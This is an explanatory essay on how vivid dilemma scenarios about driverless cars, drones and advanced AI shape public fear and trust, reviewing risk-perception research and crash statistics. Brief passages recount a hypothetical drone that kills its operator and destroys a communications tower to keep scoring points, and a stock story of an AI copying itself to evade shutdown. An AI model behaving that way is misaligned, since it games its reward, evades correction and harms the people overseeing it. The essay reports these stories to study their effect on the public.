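# How vivid dilemma scenarios shape public trust and fear of autonomous AI

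## Dilemma scenarios and the two claims about them

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, some weapons and the more independent kinds of AI software. Much of the public argument about these systems relies on short invented stories. In the best known, a driverless car is carrying one passenger along a city street when ten pedestrians appear in front of it, too close for it to stop in time. The car will kill the ten if it stays on course, but if it swerves, it will hit a barrier and kill its passenger.

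Reading a dilemma scenario about a self-driving car may make a person more afraid to ride in one, lower their opinion of the engineering, or lead them to wonder for the first time whose life the software prioritizes. It may also do very little. These effects are separate, and much of the disagreement about such stories comes from confusing them.

The car story comes from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. In this thought experiment, the driver of a runaway trolley can kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan began the survey research on the car version with *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016; reprinted with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*). They put crash scenarios to 1,928 Americans in six online surveys. The same researchers then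 helped launch the Moral Machine, a website that presented such scenarios to millions of people.

### What counts as a dilemma scenario

A dilemma scenario is a short, concrete story in which an autonomous system faces a grave choice or commits a grave act. In a dilemma in the strict sense, every option open to the machine does harm. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets four conditions for what he calls a trolley case: the car must choose one of two actions; it knows the outcome of each; each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties; and no choice satisfies all their interests.

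Critics often object to the condition about knowledge. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, points out that a real driverless car makes a long sequence of probabilistic decisions from incomplete sensor data, rather than a single choice between two guaranteed outcomes. That is a fair description of driving, and it is one reason to distinguish the scenarios from three other things that readers easily mistake them for.

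A forecast gives a number or a date for what will happen, so events can prove it wrong. Bonnefon and colleagues repeated a forecast when they wrote that autonomous vehicles could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. The scenario of the ten pedestrians makes no prediction, so no number of safe journeys can refute it. A report of a real event has a date, a place and usually a victim. For example, the first fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, happened in May 2016. In a staged test, researchers place an AI model in an invented situation to see whether it will do harm. Because the situation is invented but the model's behaviour is real, such tests are easy to misreport, either as real incidents or as pure fiction.

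In 2023, the same story about a military drone circulated in quick succession as a staged test, a thought experiment and a warning about the future. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described to a conference in London a drone in training to destroy missile sites. The drone earned points for each site, and a human operator sometimes refused it permission to fire, so it killed the operator. When the trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* first reported this as a simulated test. Hamilton then told the conference's organisers that he had misspoken, that the story was hypothetical and came from outside the military, and that "we've never run that experiment". He still called it "a plausible outcome", which is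 a loose forecast.

### Cars, weapons and advanced AI

Most of the true dilemmas are about cars. The drone story is not one, since the drone can obey without harming anyone. *Slaughterbots* is not one either. This 2017 film from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, is about weapons that use AI to identify and kill people without human intervention. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, announced a sequel in which any group seeking to attack a population can obtain these weapons, and acknowledged that some critics had found the original unrealistic. The makers wanted to persuade, and Crowder (2017), interviewing the computer scientist Stuart Russell about his part in the film, told him that it had made a risk vivid to the public in a way that very few things do. An example of a true weapons dilemma would be a system that can stop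 an attack only by firing on a target with bystanders beside it.

In the stock story about advanced AI, a system learns that its operators mean to shut it down, copies itself to computers they do not control, and carries on with its own plans. Here too the machine does not have to choose between two harms, and the loss of control is what frightens people. Researchers also use less dramatic scenarios. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey that asked 960 Americans about 24 hypothetical failures of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants read short accounts of someone's use of an AI system leading to harm, then ranked the user, the developer and the system by how responsible each was.

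Whether a story is a true dilemma affects what we can learn from people's reactions to it. The swerving car scenario requires a choice between harms, so people's answers show how they trade one against another. Hardly anyone needs to think about whether the drone should have killed its operator. That story is connected to larger questions, such as whether a machine should ever decide to kill, but readers have to raise those themselves.

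### The distortion claim and the value claim

The distortion claim is that dilemma scenarios raise fear and lower acceptance more than accurate information about the risk would justify. Furey and Hill (2020) make this claim most bluntly in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*. They argue that very few accidents resemble a trolley case and most come from human error, so even cars with the wrong rule for dilemmas would prevent far more deaths than they caused. In their view, the Moral Machine has created needless resistance to the cars by making these cases "so unrepresentatively salient", and will cause needless deaths if nobody corrects the impression.

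The argument about lives saved is strong if the cars are as safe as Furey and Hill expect. Their evidence for the psychological claim is much weaker. It consists mainly of the project's popularity and its place at the top of Google's results on the ethics of self-driving cars, and they do not compare people who have seen the dilemmas with people who have not. The psychological claim is false if people who read a dilemma end up no more afraid, and no less willing to ride, than similar people who read accurate crash figures. It is also false if their fear rises only as far as the figures warrant, but testing that requires a standard for warranted fear, which people disagree about.

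Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, offers only weak evidence against the claim that dilemma scenarios increase fear. People who had taken part in earlier dilemma studies gave the problem about the same weight as people who had not. But only 14.5% of the 1,006 participants had taken part in such studies, and they had not been assigned to do so. There was also no unexposed group, because everyone in the survey read about the dilemma before rating it. The ratings measured the dilemma's importance to participants rather than their fear.

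According to the value claim, exposure to dilemmas brings out stable preferences that safety statistics do not. A crash rate gives the number of deaths per million miles, but not who died, whether the car put them in danger or failed to rescue them, or whether anyone would accept the rule that decided the outcome. Roff thinks the trolley problem is a distraction, but reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's defence that the cases isolate whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Keeling compares the cases to the ideal gas law, which describes how pressure, volume and temperature vary together in real gases even though no real gas is ideal. Keeling argues that a case that never occurs can likewise show which features of an action make it right or wrong.

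Keeling's argument, however, is about what morality requires, while the value claim is about what the public wants. If the value claim is true, a person will give much the same answer next month, incidental changes of wording or layout will not overturn it, and a morally relevant change will shift it. Bonnefon and colleagues found that a morally relevant change did shift answers. Average approval of sacrificing the passenger was 23% when it saved one pedestrian and rose with the number of lives saved. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, tried some incidental changes. They gave half their participants a 15-second limit and gave everyone a "no preference" button. Swerving to spare the pedestrians remained the majority choice, at 62.5% of answers, but people chose "no preference" almost one time in five, so an experimenter who forces a choice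 will record some preferences that people do not have.

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), a paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, argues that the cases are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. That complaint is different from both claims. A preference can be stable, for example, and still be useless to an engineer.

The two claims can also both be true of one scenario, and a little decision theory shows how. On the usual account, which Keeling sets out, the value of an action is a weighted sum over the ways the world might be:

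expected value = Σ (probability of each possible situation × value of the outcome in that situation)

Safety statistics help people estimate how likely different outcomes are, whereas a dilemma stipulates the situation and leaves them to judge only how good or bad each outcome would be. Readers go wrong when they treat the vividness of the story as evidence about the probabilities too. Someone can reach a firm, considered view that the car should spare the larger number in the case of the ten pedestrians, and still vastly overestimate how often cars face that choice. Bonnefon and colleagues expected both effects from the start. They wrote that such situations might be "exceedingly rare" and that their emotional force would probably give them "disproportionate weight" in decisions about the cars. They also wrote that programmers would need a rule for these situations even if they never arose.

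A drop in acceptance counts as distortion only if it comes from a mistaken or exaggerated sense of the risk, which makes the distortion claim harder to test. A person who refuses a car on learning that it might sacrifice its passenger may have judged the probability correctly and object to the rule itself.

### Fear, two kinds of trust, and acceptance

Researchers have to measure these reactions separately because a story can change one without changing the others. Fear is an emotion, and people can feel it alongside enthusiasm. Gill asked people to rate how fearful and how excited they were about autonomous vehicles on two nine-point scales, and the averages were nearly equal, at 5.5 for fear and 5.4 for excitement. Gill interprets this as ambivalence, though the same averages could come from two groups, one mostly fearful and the other mostly excited.

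Trust is harder to define. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017), define it as comfort in making oneself vulnerable to another entity in pursuit of some benefit. People can feel that comfort for quite different reasons. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) describes a questionnaire whose developers were surprised to find that ratings of trustworthiness fell into four groups: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. The first two make up competence trust, the belief that a system works well, and the last two make up integrity trust, the belief that it acts on acceptable principles. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) gives a military example of how competence and integrity can differ. A weapon that carries out fewer of its strikes may be the more ethical one if this is because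 its designers built in safeguards for civilians.

The swerving car scenario also shows the difference between the two claims. In the story, the car is fully competent because it detects everyone and can predict exactly what each manoeuvre will do. The story gives readers reason to wonder whose safety the car would put first, but not to conclude that driverless cars drive badly.

Acceptance means willingness to use, buy, ride in or share public space with a system. A person may be willing to share the road with a car they would never buy. Integrity trust affects acceptance because people can refuse to use a machine whose ethics they reject. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* describes this as an opt-out, and even the best moral program does no good if people won't use the machine. Most studies record only what people say they would do. Gill cites earlier research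 in which people who had said they strongly intended to adopt a new product became reluctant as the time to do so approached.

### Polls and survey experiments

Polls can show how widespread a feeling is, and they do this best when the sample resembles the whole population. Shariff and colleagues cite one in which 78% of Americans reported fearing a ride in an autonomous vehicle and 19% said they would trust the car. But polls are a poor guide to causes. If the people who had read most about trolley cases were also the most afraid, the stories might have frightened them, or frightened people might seek out the stories.

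A survey experiment avoids this problem through random assignment, in which chance decides who reads which material. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants read instructions about unavoidable crashes that were identical except that some described a person driving, while others described an autonomous vehicle and defined the term. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, temperament and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the text.

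The experimenter also needs a control group, which gets no treatment or a neutral one and shows what people would have answered anyway. Every participant in the six surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues considered a crash scenario, so the surveys can show how opinion shifts when the details of the story change, but not how reading any such story affects opinion compared with reading none. A direct test of the distortion claim would need at least three groups, which would read a dilemma, accurate crash figures or a neutral passage and then answer the same questions about fear, both kinds of trust, and acceptance. A fourth group could read both the dilemma and the figures, to test whether the figures undo any effect of the dilemma.

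Studies often randomise one part of their design and leave another fixed. Tolmeijer and colleagues randomly assigned 406 people to see crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. But to measure willingness to use self-driving cars, they gave everyone six descriptions in the same order: neutral facts, then crashes, then benefits and comparisons with human drivers. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness fell from 0.62 to 0.38 when the descriptions turned to crashes and rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they turned to benefits. These changes are large, but because the order never varied, nobody can separate the effect of each description from the effect of everything before it.

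Preregistration guards against mistaking a lucky result for a real effect. Before collecting any data, researchers file a dated plan stating their predictions, how many people they will recruit and how they will analyse the answers. Without a plan, someone with several outcomes and several versions of a story can try comparisons until one looks impressive. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one comparison in twenty will pass by luck when there is no real effect. Both Gill and Tolmeijer and colleagues also published their data, a separate safeguard that lets other people recheck the calculations.

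Gill had people divide 100 points among ten challenges facing autonomous vehicles, so an even split would give each challenge ten. The choice between passenger and pedestrian received the highest average, 13.8 points, compared with 12.1 for bad weather and 7.0 for what to do at a yellow light. Both gaps were statistically significant by a wide margin, which means only that they are unlikely to be luck. Gill also reports Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, which here is the average gap divided by the spread of individual people's gaps. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The lead over yellow lights had a d of 0.70, and the lead over bad weather had a d of 0.14. If individual gaps follow a bell curve, about 76 people in 100 put the dilemma ahead of yellow lights, but only about 55 in 100 put it ahead of bad weather.

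## How a vivid scenario raises perceived risk

Readers of the story about the car and the ten pedestrians learn nothing about how often cars face that choice, so if the story makes driverless cars seem more dangerous, some other feature of it must be responsible. Psychologists have looked for such features since the 1970s, mostly by studying hazards unrelated to autonomous systems, such as nuclear power, cancer and electric shocks. Applying their results to dilemma scenarios therefore takes some inference.

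### Dread and unfamiliarity

Cars kill and injure far more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. To find out why, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues had members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, rate 30 activities and technologies on nine seven-point scales in a study published in 1978. On two of the scales, participants rated how well science and the people exposed understood the risk. On the others, they rated whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how far skill or care can prevent a death, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, how much gut-level dread it arouses, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

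Averaging the answers gives each hazard nine scores, one per scale. Fischhoff and colleagues then looked for scales whose scores rise and fall together across the 30 hazards, because a single factor can stand in for several such scales. They used factor analysis to find a small set of factors that reproduces most of the pattern, and needed only two, which they named dread risk and unknown risk. Nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable extreme on almost every scale.

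Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans and found that the rating scales clustered. Correlations range from 1, when two scores rise together perfectly, to −1, when one falls as the other rises. In the first cluster, people felt more dread of hazards they thought likely to be fatal (0.75) or to kill many at once (0.68), and less dread of hazards they could control (−0.70). In the second, risks that were poorly understood by the people exposed were also poorly understood by science (0.85), and tended to be new and slow to do harm. People ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. Dread had more influence than in 1978, and lack of choice and control contributed more to dread.

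Their ratings of cars and airliners suggest that people might dread a car more when they ride as passengers than when they drive. On the control scale, where 7 means fully controllable, cars averaged 4.41 and commercial aviation 2.68. On the dread scale, cars averaged 2.56 and aviation 4.49. A driverless car takes control away from the person inside it, and a story in which it kills that person draws attention to the loss. But greater dread may not mean higher perceived risk. When participants in the same survey judged the risk of dying, with the safest item fixed at 10, cars scored 50 and commercial aviation only 34.

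People did not necessarily want the hazards they rated as riskiest to be made safer. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet participants judged their current level of risk to be about acceptable. Those who had rated risks thought cars would need to be nearly eight times safer to be acceptable. In 1978, people most wanted to reduce the risk of hazards with higher risk scores, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship. Their sample was small and came from a different population, so the change may not be real. The result is still a reason to measure fear of a machine separately from support for restricting it.

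Recent research on AI has used similar rating scales to study broader questions. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) studies what the public expects of AI and how people trade its risks against its benefits. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how the general public and academic AI experts rate AI's risk, benefit and overall value. Such ratings can show that people consider AI risky without showing whether dread or unfamiliarity is the reason. The common story of a system that copies itself to avoid being shut down would presumably score high on both factors, since the danger is uncontrollable, catastrophic, new and poorly understood. The swerving car is a less obvious case, because road deaths are familiar and the number of victims is small.

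These findings are patterns across different hazards, and nobody in either study read a story. Researchers have to vary a hazard's description to show that the description can change how risky the hazard seems.

### Feelings, examples and imagined events

In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the affect heuristic, in which people judge how risky something is by how bad it feels. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read passages describing either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated both again. Participants changed both ratings, even though each passage described only one, as they would if they relied on a general feeling rather than judging risks and benefits separately. Reading that the risks were high, for example, also made the benefits look smaller.

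Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They confirmed the pattern, except that describing a technology's benefits as low did not make it seem riskier. Risk ratings also seemed easier to shift than benefit ratings. The result suggests that a frightening story about a driverless car could lower people's opinion of the car's benefits, such as mobility for people who cannot drive, even though the story has no bearing on those benefits.

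Whether feelings cause the effect is less certain than the name "affect heuristic" implies. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original showed that emotion linked the two ratings. A reader might reason, without emotion, that a technology with serious hazards is probably badly designed in other ways too. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across their 30 hazards. However, they had different people rate risks and benefits, and told each group to ignore the other question, so one person's overall feeling had little chance to affect both ratings. An experiment that Efendic and colleagues cite provides more direct evidence for emotion, because photographs of flooded houses increased the perceived risk.

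People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Availability* (1973) by reading out lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. Of the 99 people who judged whether a list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Those names seemed more numerous because they were easier to recall.

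Vividness also distorts estimates of how many people die from different causes. Slovic and other psychologists told people that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, the figure at the time, and asked them to estimate deaths from 40 other causes. People had a fair idea of which causes were common, but they overestimated dramatic ones such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimated quieter ones such as diabetes. Vivid events change behaviour too. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites research showing that the proportion of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as vivid memories fade.

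Unlike earthquakes and murders, dilemma scenarios are invented, so they can mislead through availability only if people treat imagined events somewhat like remembered ones. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reports a test of this that John Carroll ran just before the 1976 US presidential election. He asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Although nobody had learned anything new about the campaign, each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did.

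Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about a fictitious illness that was spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. Those who struggled to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. A gradual transfer of decisions from people to software is harder to picture than a car swerving into a barrier, so asking someone to imagine the transfer might make it seem less likely.

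Stories also contain details, which can make them more convincing than they should be. By the rules of probability, two things cannot be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be likelier than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman report testing 115 participants at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination, more than three times as high.

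Stories about AI can lead readers into the same mistake the forecasters made. "A system discovers the plan to shut it down, copies itself to another company's computers and resists its operators" must be less likely than "a system resists its operators", because the shorter version includes every other way this could happen. The longer version may still seem likelier because it supplies a cause. But the people who read it may not have overestimated the danger. The two groups of forecasters saw different questions, so those who read the bare version may have failed to think of an invasion and estimated too low. A scenario can correct such an oversight as well as mislead, and the experiment cannot show which estimate was closer to the truth.

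### Paying to avoid a shock

People may also fear an unlikely event almost as much as a likely one, even when they know it is unlikely. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. He distinguishes it from the availability heuristic, in which people estimate the likelihood badly rather than largely ignoring it.

The standard demonstration is *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Participants imagined an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and stated how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some, the bad outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". Each participant considered either a 1% or a 99% chance.

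The median payments make more sense beside the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the harm. For the $20 penalty, the calculation is simple:

1% chance: 0.01 × $20 = $0.20

99% chance: 0.99 × $20 = $19.80

An electric shock has no market price, but the amount people would pay to avoid a 99% chance of one gives a rough value. If that amount is $10, avoiding a certain shock is worth about $10 ÷ 0.99, or $10.10, and the expected loss from a 1% chance is about ten cents.

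| Outcome | Chance | Expected loss | Median payment | Payment ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | 1% | $0.20 | $1 | 5 |
| Losing $20 | 99% | $19.80 | $18 | 0.9 |
| Electric shock | 1% | about $0.10 | $7 | about 69 |
| Electric shock | 99% | $10 (by assumption) | $10 | 1 |

People overpaid to avoid a small chance of losing money, and overpaid far more to avoid a small chance of a painful shock. When the chance of a shock rose 99-fold, the amount they paid to avoid it rose by less than half.

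Offering $7 is partly defensible, because waiting for a possible shock is unpleasant in itself and someone might reasonably pay to avoid the wait. Loewenstein, Hsee and colleagues (2001) proposed in *Risk as Feelings* that feelings about a risk affect decisions in a way that theories based on calculating consequences leave out. Sunstein describes some of the evidence they collected. In one set of studies, people counted down to a shock, and their physical arousal depended on how strong the shock would be but not on how likely it was. In another study, people set prices for risky investments. The probability of a loss affected their prices but had little effect on how worried they said they were. A person could therefore be afraid of a driverless car and still make a sensible decision about riding in one.

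The evidence for probability neglect is also less consistent than its fame suggests. Rottenstreich and Hsee had proposed that emotion distorts how people weigh the chances of attractive outcomes too. They found that most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was only 1%. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce this in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated well-known experiments at many sites. According to FORRT's entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in its database of replications, the difference was tiny and in the wrong direction (d = −0.08). The failed replication concerned these prizes, not a related experiment in which people wanted the same amount of money to accept a painful shock whether it was certain or had a 1% chance of happening.

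Sunstein's own experiment is closer to a dilemma scenario because it varies only the vividness of a description. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000. Half the students read only that it was a risk of cancer, and half read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and destroyed the internal organs. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. The proportional rise was less than half as large with the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but neither this difference nor the overall effect of the gruesome wording was statistically significant.

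Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report the same test at Harvard Law School. The tenfold increase in risk quadrupled the average payment for the plainly described cancer, from $59 to $241, but raised it only from $211 to $250 for the gruesome one. At the higher risk, the two descriptions therefore produced almost the same payment. Together, the two experiments suggest that vivid wording matters most when the risk is smallest, but this finding is tentative at best because some of the groups had fewer than 20 students.

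People find small probabilities hard to use even when nothing is frightening them. Sunstein cites a study in which people were willing to pay the same average insurance premium against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. In another, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. People seem to sort such risks into "safe" and "unsafe", and after a frightening story they may reclassify a risk as unsafe without changing their estimate of its probability. A crash rate per million miles, presented alone, may be too hard to interpret to reverse that change.

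Showing people how a risk compares with normal levels somewhat reduces the effect of outrage. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which provokes outrage, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into basements and provokes very little. People responded to the difference in outrage about as strongly as to a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers showed how the risks compared with normal levels, outrage still had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold difference. One accurate statistic may therefore not cancel the effect of a frightening story, although people do not ignore numbers completely, since the comparison did shrink the effect.

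Availability and neglect call for different responses. Correct figures should reduce people's fear if a story has made them overestimate how often cars face fatal dilemmas, but people who already know the dilemmas are rare and are afraid anyway will learn nothing new from the figures. An experimenter can separate the two by asking readers to estimate the frequency as well as rate their fear. Without the estimate, as Sunstein acknowledges, it is often hard to tell which explains the fear.

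### How much vividness and fear persuade

Despite these experiments, research on persuasion does not show that a vivid story nearly always persuades people better than a dull fact. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the early experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) and found that colourful wording usually persuaded people no better than plain wording. Individual case histories were more persuasive than statistics, but this may be partly because they also offer a person to sympathise with and a cause for what happens.

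Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly found in *Vividness Can Undermine the Persuasiveness of Messages* (1993) that vivid language made an argument less persuasive to people who weren't paying close attention, apparently because the images distracted them from the point. When people concentrated, the vivid and plain versions were about equally persuasive. A gory description of a crash might therefore be memorable without making readers more likely to accept the writer's conclusion about driverless cars.

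Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found mixed results on whether stories or statistics are more persuasive. *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* (Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss, 1997) found a small advantage for statistics, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. If the same holds for driverless cars, a survey that measures only whether people think the cars are dangerous could miss much of a story's effect, which might show up in whether they plan to ride in one.

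Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, concluded that statistics generally persuade better when people are not emotionally involved, while anecdotes persuade better when a threat is severe or personal. Most dilemma scenarios are about death, and in the car scenarios the reader could be the victim, so these stories should be relatively persuasive. The scenarios about distant military systems are severe but less personal.

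There is more evidence about fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat to persuade people to act on it. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. They found a modest average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (d = 0.29). Assuming normal distributions, if we pick at random one person who saw the frightening message and one from the comparison group, the first will have moved further in the intended direction about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was larger when the message told people how to protect themselves, and they found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

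Some researchers doubt that fear appeals reliably change behaviour. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok's meta-analysis, *Threatening Communication* (2013), included only experiments that measured behaviour and independently varied the threat and people's ability to deal with it. In these studies, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. The stricter selection left far fewer experiments, but it tests the role of coping more directly than an average over all kinds of message.

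*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which presents a questionnaire for measuring how threatened people feel by AI, also gives coping a central place. According to the theory behind it, people feel fear when they see a serious threat and no good way to cope, but accept the message when both the threat and their ability to cope seem high. A health campaign can tell smokers to quit, whereas the story about the ten pedestrians gives readers nothing to do except perhaps stay out of driverless cars, which does not help someone on the pavement. So the story may produce fear more readily than any particular change of mind. But this is a prediction from the theory, and fear appeals that recommend an action are an imperfect guide to stories that recommend none. Messages about AI that combine fear with hope would be a closer test.

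### From one reader to the public

People are more likely to hear of a dilemma scenario from a news site, a campaign or a friend than to read it in a psychologist's questionnaire, and the scenario may change as it is passed on. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out a framework for this process. It borrows the term "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal as it passes from source to receiver. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, activist groups and circles of friends act as "amplification stations", which select some of the information they receive, interpret it, attach values to it and pass on a new version.

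Kasperson and colleagues name four features of information that may affect how far a risk is amplified: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. Repeated reports may increase concern even if they are accurate, since they draw attention away from other risks and help people recall past failures. Arguments between experts can make the public doubt that anyone understands the danger. Giving both sides may not help either. In an experiment by Kip Viscusi, described by Sunstein, people who received conflicting risk estimates from government and industry gave more weight to the alarming estimate, whichever side it came from.

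During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, reports circulated that a hydrogen bubble could explode inside the reactor within two days and release radioactive material into the atmosphere. This gave people a short, concrete story of catastrophe. The explosion never happened, but Kasperson and colleagues consider it certain that the reports increased public fear. They thought the radiation released in the accident was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and greater opposition to nuclear power.

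Changing how a story is labelled can also raise perceived risk. The story about the drone that killed its operator began as a thought experiment, but the news reported it as a simulated test, which made it seem like an experimental result. The label mattered because people react not only to the harm an event does but also to what it seems to reveal about a technology, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck may kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, because people think they understand how trains fail. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause more alarm because it suggests that the operators don't understand the system and that worse may follow. On this account, a drone that really had attacked its operator in a simulation would be important news even though no one was hurt.

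Effects can then spread beyond the original source. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption fell by more than 25%, and French producers lost sales along with the Swiss. A scare about one manufacturer's driverless car could damage other manufacturers' reputations in the same way, but the framework cannot predict whether it would. Kasperson and colleagues called the framework "fledgling" and left open whether a full theory would ever predict public responses to a new risk. Because the framework includes so many stations and features, researchers can easily use it to explain a scare afterwards, but it is much harder for them to specify in advance what would count against the explanation.

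They also reject the idea that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. Without a true risk, there would be no standard for judging whether fear is distorted. Yet they describe some risks as attenuated, meaning that they attract less concern than the evidence warrants. Their examples include indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. People have long experience of driving, and most trips end safely, which reassures them whether or not the risk is low. A vivid story about a driverless car may therefore seem especially alarming because ordinary cars get so little attention.

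## How rare the dilemmas are and what counts as excessive fear

Anyone who calls the fear of driverless cars excessive has to say how much fear would be reasonable. That depends on how dangerous the cars are and how often they have to choose between victims, as they do in the dilemma scenarios. There are now good figures on how often one company's cars crash, but almost none on how often any car faces such a choice.

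### Crash rates with and without a driver

Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
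|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for injury crashes because about a third of those crashes go unreported.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers removed every crash that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported to the police. That left 22% of the 736 crashes in their data for all companies. Per mile,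 Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The difference in reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

No one can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their mileage. Using mileage from other sources does not work well. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California, and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. Comparing this with the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles is unreliable, because the database includes near misses and software faults, and some of the incidents happened outside California. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash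 types in driverless and human driving, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore cover every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any type of crash has become rarer.

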